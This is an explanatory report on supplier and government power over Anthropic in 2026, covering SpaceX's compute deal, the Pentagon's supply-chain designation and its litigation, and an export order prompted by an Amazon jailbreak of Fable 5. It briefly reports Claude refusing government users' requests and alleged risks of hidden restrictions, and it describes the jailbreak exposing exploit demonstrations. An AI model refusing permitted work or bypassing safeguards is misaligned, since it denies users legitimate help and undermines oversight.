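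While other developers are waiting for chips, SpaceX therefore depends on Anthropic less than a third of revenue suggests. That could change quickly. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, and Musk expects at least 13 by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). SpaceX would then have more than seven times as much capacity to rent out, and few developers rent on that scale.

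Anthropic may already be preparing to leave the deal. According to an unconfirmed summary of a November meeting, Anthropic executives told analysts that the deal would not run past mid-2027. Musk says Anthropic told him the opposite, and that it most likely wants another 10 gigawatts. Such rumours would help both sides in a negotiation, so neither version is strong evidence.

### Whether a supplier's veto could make AI safer

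A developer under commercial pressure may keep running a model that it ought to withdraw. The compute supplier could stop the model sooner than a court or regulator could. Before leasing out Colossus 1, Musk met Anthropic's staff and asked what they do to ensure that Claude is good for humanity.

The veto would apply only to SpaceX's own machines, however. Claude would continue to run at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so all the large suppliers would have to act together to stop a dangerous model completely. If only one of them cut Anthropic off, Anthropic would be short of chips and might cut safety tests before it cut service to paying customers. A supplier also has trouble detecting harm, because it usually can't see what customers ask a model to do.

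It is also unclear what would count as harm. Hajdari observes in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that Musk has named no threshold, so he alone could decide. He would be judging a competitor whose loss of capacity could help Grok. Hajdari also notes that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days in early 2026, so SpaceX's own standards are open to question.

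Musk's idea of harm has also been broad. In February he called Claude "misanthropic and evil", complaining that it was biased against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026). A developer that feared such a supplier might change its model's answers to political questions, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. By July Musk was writing that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic". The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years, and that the provision mattered less than the person in charge of it.

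A supplier's power to cut off a customer would be more useful for safety if the contract defined harm and gave the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the outcome. The expert panel on AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is a precedent. A panel on harm would have to decide within hours in an emergency, and the supplier would have to compensate any customer it cut off without the panel's approval.

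### How cloud companies have cut off other customers

Cloud companies have cut customers off several times since 2021. None of the customers in the four best-known cases was a frontier developer. They used the cloud for a website, stored recordings or office email, which are much easier to move than a cluster of 200,000 chips.

Amazon hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the service at the end of the next day. In the preceding weeks Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such posts. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because another part of the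 contract let Amazon suspend or terminate immediately if a customer broke its rules. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with a smaller host.

The ruling suggests that a similar suspension clause in Anthropic's contract with Amazon might let Amazon stop running Claude without breaching the contract, even though Anthropic surely negotiated its terms and Parler had accepted standard ones.

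The case closest to a safety veto involved Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, commissioned a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The unit is not known to have challenged the decision in court. It had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

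Microsoft enforced its limit on surveillance even though the customer was powerful, which shows that a supplier's rules can have some effect. But it acted only after journalists had investigated. Its own earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms. The customer also had time to move its data to a competitor.

In the other two cases Microsoft was responding to sanctions. The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft blocked the company's access to email and Teams software, without warning according to Nayara. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled. The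 lawsuit may have hastened this, but Microsoft mentioned only its discussions with the EU.

Accounts differ on how Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email. The United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his account and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to his disconnection. The company has not said publicly who disconnected him or how much warning he had. Khan probably could not have forced Microsoft to continue, because American companies risk penalties if they serve someone under US sanctions. Later in 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

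A contract that barred the supplier from ending service would not have helped Khan or Nayara much, because suppliers usually put sanctions law ahead of their contracts. A government can thus make a supplier act against a customer it would prefer to keep, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic in 2026.

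## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have cut Anthropic off from nearly all its compute. Its compute suppliers stayed because the law gave Hegseth a much narrower power than he had claimed. Anthropic kept both limits but lost its military work.

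### Two limits in a military contract

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military some uses it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

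Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, officials can legally buy location records, and a model could combine them with other data into a profile of almost anyone, so a promise to obey the law would not rule this out.

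Anthropic set both limits in its terms, but it could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing those terms on military systems.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael kept exchanging drafts until early March, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

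Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes its products from certain federal systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to the military, while compelling its supply implies that the military needs it.

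Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that, effective immediately, the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

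### Why the ban threatened Anthropic's compute

Anthropic depended on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia for servers and chips, and all four supply the military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Renting a server to Anthropic is commercial activity, and so is selling Claude to a bank through Amazon's cloud, so if the ban had applied as Hegseth wrote it, each supplier would have had to stop doing business with either Anthropic or the military.

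Having several suppliers did not protect Anthropic against an order addressed to all of them. Moving to a smaller cloud company without military customers would not have helped, because that company would still have needed chips from Nvidia. If the suppliers had obeyed, Anthropic would have had to give up most of its business to keep its two limits.

It is hard to say whether they would have obeyed a valid order of this kind. Amazon had more money at stake with Anthropic than in the Pentagon's cloud contract, and was also a large Anthropic shareholder. But a company that defied the Pentagon would also have risked its other federal contracts and any licence or merger approval it needed from the same administration.

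The suppliers waited for the formal designation, which reached Anthropic on 4 March and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. On 5 March Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic outside defence. Google and Amazon soon took the same position. Microsoft also filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic. In the federal appeals court in Washington, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supported Anthropic on behalf of four trade associations, whose combined membership includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

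The companies' later contracts are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic's large current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which launches military satellites, all began in April or May. These companies evidently did not expect the government to make them stop doing business with Anthropic. But none of them defied a binding order. They stopped offering Claude for Pentagon work and continued their other business with Anthropic where the law allowed it, so the episode doesn't show what they would do if a valid order covered all their business with a developer.

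### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. The company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
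| What the Pentagon may exclude | Products and services for national security systems | Information technology in its own systems and in contractors' work for it |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Latest result | Anthropic won in August 2026 | The Pentagon won in September 2026 |

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks, according to Lawfare. Under both laws the Secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond first, but the Secretary can act at once in urgent cases.

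Neither law supports the ban that Hegseth announced. The California court found nothing in section 3252 that lets the Secretary make all defence contractors stop working with a company. Section 4713 applies to contractors through a clause in their contracts, which forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Amazon can therefore run Claude for a bank but not in its work for the Pentagon.

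Borderline cases are harder to judge, such as accounting software that uses Claude and handles the bills for both a contractor's defence contract and its other work. According to the same article, some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic's products entirely because they can't tell which uses are prohibited. Anthropic can therefore lose customers over the designation even when the law does not require them to leave.

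The government narrowed its claim in court. At a hearing in March, its lawyer conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. In a later brief, the government said the section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic only from procurements that involve national security systems.

The government also dropped its most alarming technical allegation, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael had made the allegation in a four-page memo justifying the designation, written on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*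 (2026). Its remaining argument was that Anthropic could train hidden restrictions into a future version.

### Who decides on lawful uses

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore about who interprets the limits. If a ship's defences must shoot down drones faster than a sailor can approve each shot, someone has to decide whether that counts as autonomous warfare, and the commander has no time to consult a software company's lawyers.

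Michael said this worry was based on the negotiations. In a sworn declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, this was the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

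Even without these episodes, the military would have reason to care what a supplier might refuse later, because it takes months to replace a model that contractors have built into planning and intelligence software. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. Unlike Amodei, ministers and generals also answer to elected politicians for what the military does.

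These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company and, as Lawfare notes, the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. But ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from everything the Pentagon uses, because contractors such as Palantir had built Claude into their products. That gives a plausible purpose to a rule about contractors' military work, but not to one about their civilian work.

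Anthropic's best argument is that it was open about its limits and the Pentagon, knowing them from the start, gave it high security clearances anyway. The company also offered to help with the move to a competitor. The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. Even if the Pentagon is right that a democracy's military should decide which lawful operations it carries out, that does not give it a good reason to call a supplier a saboteur for declining to take part.

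### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another company. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, so the widest ban was in force for less than a month.

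On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if the important facts are undisputed. She rejected only its argument about the separation of powers and some claims against individual agencies. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memo that the risk was rising partly because Anthropic had been "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance".

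Lin also relied on the government's own claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and its refusal could not be the reason for the designation. This argument has some force, although Hegseth had offered on 24 February to let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting those terms.

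Lin held that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary Congress meant the statute to cover. She also held that the Pentagon had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without first hearing from the company. She called Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic a "secondary boycott" that exceeded his legal authority.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

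The three judges disagreed when they heard the case in May. Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

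On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse some tasks was manipulation, and that it could deny the military a function it needed. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

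Under this reasoning, it didn't matter that Anthropic can't access a deployed model. Katsas wrote that the military will want newer versions and can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Hegseth also didn't have to examine every contractor's every use of Claude to look for a milder measure, and could make a "clean break" instead. Anthropic complained that it had received no advance notice, but the court thought this had done no harm, because the company had since made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it in June.

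The court also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The best documented incident, in 2025, is weak evidence about military systems because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

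Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to meet the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

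The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI models. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could also "deny" a function. Amazon and Microsoft have this ability. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could designate almost any cloud company whose terms it dislikes, though it would still have to show that the exclusion is necessary.

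The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute, which has narrower wording. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to that term, which supports Katsas. But the press had covered the dispute since January, and a disagreement over a contract doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies' civilian business. Anthropic's refusal of the term seems to explain its exclusion from military work, and anger at the public dispute seems to explain the much wider ban.

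### Appeals since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the whole court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

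On 20 November, while the rehearing request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and even a rehearing would leave open whether the designation stands.

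In California, Lin has made her injunction permanent. Both sides have agreed to put the government's appeal against the March injunction on hold. Contractors therefore have to follow only the designation that survived.

### What Anthropic lost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, with a 180-day deadline. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This excludes contractors' spending on Claude for military work, and Anthropic has not published how much of that it lost.

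In the first weeks, the action also did some damage to Anthropic's business outside defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, according to the California court. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

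Anthropic's revenue grew by billions of dollars in both the second and the third quarter, which suggests that losing military work did the company little harm overall. The growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done, because Lin had blocked it before the second quarter began. A developer that sold mainly to governments, or that could not afford two lawsuits, might have given in under the narrower designation alone.

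### What its rivals accepted

Both limits are still in Anthropic's terms, but they no longer apply to most of the Pentagon's use of AI, because the Pentagon has turned to other developers. xAI accepted the clause on lawful uses for classified work a few days before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of his post.

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that its contract protected against both. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems. In an internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

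OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can change what OpenAI's clause forbids by changing its own policy, while Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same. OpenAI's technical safeguards might prove more useful than a written promise that Anthropic had no means of checking, but that depends on what the safeguards block, which outsiders can't see.

Google reportedly agreed in April to allow its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". According to reports, the contract states that the parties don't intend the AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements on lawful use in classified networks with companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. These five companies accepted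 Pentagon terms that Anthropic had rejected, but kept Anthropic as a customer.

OpenAI may have accepted weaker terms because it had just seen the Pentagon act against Anthropic, or because it was content to let the government decide how the military uses its models. It had said publicly that it wanted similar limits, which makes pressure a plausible explanation. But it was also winning a contract that its main competitor had just lost, and nobody has published evidence that it tried to hold out for stronger terms.

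Anthropic's refusal was therefore costly, but the company could easily afford it once the courts and its suppliers had limited the ban to military work. The supply-chain statutes let the Pentagon control only what it and its contractors buy, whereas the export-control order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June did not depend on the government being a customer.

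## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government demanded more caution than Anthropic had chosen, whereas in their dispute over military use it wanted the company to drop limits on its models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreigners access to them without a licence. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards. A developer's home government can evidently force a model off the market within hours, but this order probably made Fable 5 only slightly safer.

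### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in its Glasswing programme, who use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that could help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before launch.

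Amazon's researchers nevertheless found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

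An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Amazon set off the shutdown without interfering with any servers. Nobody has shown that Jassy expected export controls, and Amazon's large stake in Anthropic gave it reason not to want them. But a supplier that tests a developer's models can limit the developer by telling the government what it finds, and a confidentiality clause would do little to stop it from reporting a threat to national security.

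### How one letter can stop a model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export goods, software or technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items for exporters to check, and Anthropic's models were not on it. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

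BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to send the models to any country, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

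Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The other lets the department require a licence for an item that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

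The letter also applied to foreigners living in the United States, because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule is meant to stop people from taking home knowledge that the company may not export. A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

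### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was legally weakest in treating ordinary use as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control: the weights, the model's answers, and any access to the running model.

Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's customers never received the weights. They only sent requests over the internet and got answers. BIS published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and companies have relied on them since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would have been unnecessary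 if existing law already covered remote access.

The government's best reply is that access might give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled disclosure, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

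The government could argue instead that some answers are controlled technology, for instance if they contain what someone needs to build cyberattack software. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. It would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop them. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) makes the government's case more broadly, arguing that the rules have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. That supports controlling the model in general, but it leaves open whether a customer who types a question receives the technology.

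Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On 18 June they asked Lutnick whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the act requires before it treats something as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such a letter didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the order a week later.

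### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality while they were using its models. Billing addresses and login locations don't establish it, since a French student may have a billing address in Texas and an American may log in from Paris. Many requests also come through a customer's software, so Anthropic sees the company's account but not which employee made the request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such software can automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Each answer to such a request could have been an offence, and the order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it.

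Anthropic could not have limited the models to Americans on the evening of 12 June, but with a few weeks' notice it might have kept them running for American organisations that vouched for their users. That would still have been difficult, since most large American companies employ foreigners. When Lutnick later let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, he exempted their foreign employees too.

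Customers who used the models through a cloud company also lost access. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time Amazon announced that, at Anthropic's request, it was revoking access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Google's and Microsoft's customers lost Fable 5 as well. Switching clouds or moving to a data centre in another country could not restore access, because the order bound Anthropic and covered the model wherever it ran.

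Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available on all three clouds. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that on 29 June, with the order still in force, Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry, its service for businesses that build with AI. Most customers could therefore carry on with a weaker model. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the new models into their daily work were interrupted mid-task, usually with no right to compensation.

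R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because authorities track goods by serial numbers and inspections. That is a good argument against controlling weights that anybody can download, but it doesn't apply to a model that runs only on machines its developer controls or can have switched off. In this case the chokepoint was Anthropic, which complied with the order in less than five hours.

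### What the two sides disputed

The government says Anthropic put sales before safety. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that Amodei had refused, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Anthropic regarded the weakness as minor. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity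 executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. The comparison is Anthropic's own, but outsiders could easily refute it if it were false, since most of those models are on sale.

The jailbreak can't be the whole explanation, because the order also covered Mythos 5, which was never meant to have Fable 5's safeguards. Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off a global telecoms company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

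These worries match the reason Lutnick gave in his letter, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. They would justify stricter vetting of Mythos customers, but they are a poor reason to cut off every British or Canadian user of Fable 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that the White House did not raise Chinese access when the two discussed the order.

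Some observers saw the order as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied this, although Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. That request makes it less likely that revenge was the main motive. It doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic a legal order but only made a request to OpenAI, though by then OpenAI had seen what could follow a refusal.

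Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to stop a dangerous release. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter contained no specific evidence, and the department had published no criteria for imposing or lifting such an order.

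The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, weeks of consultation would have left banks and power grids exposed. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous this class of model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that the company had written the legal case against itself. But an emergency justifies acting before a hearing, not withholding the evidence from the company that has to repair the fault. Anthropic's complaint about the missing evidence is therefore much stronger than any complaint about the haste.

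### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks continued almost daily. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it again. He reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

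On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services, and a developer at the Japanese firm Classmethod found it working on Amazon's cloud the same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it abroad, but said it was still coordinating with the government before giving it to more partners, American or foreign.

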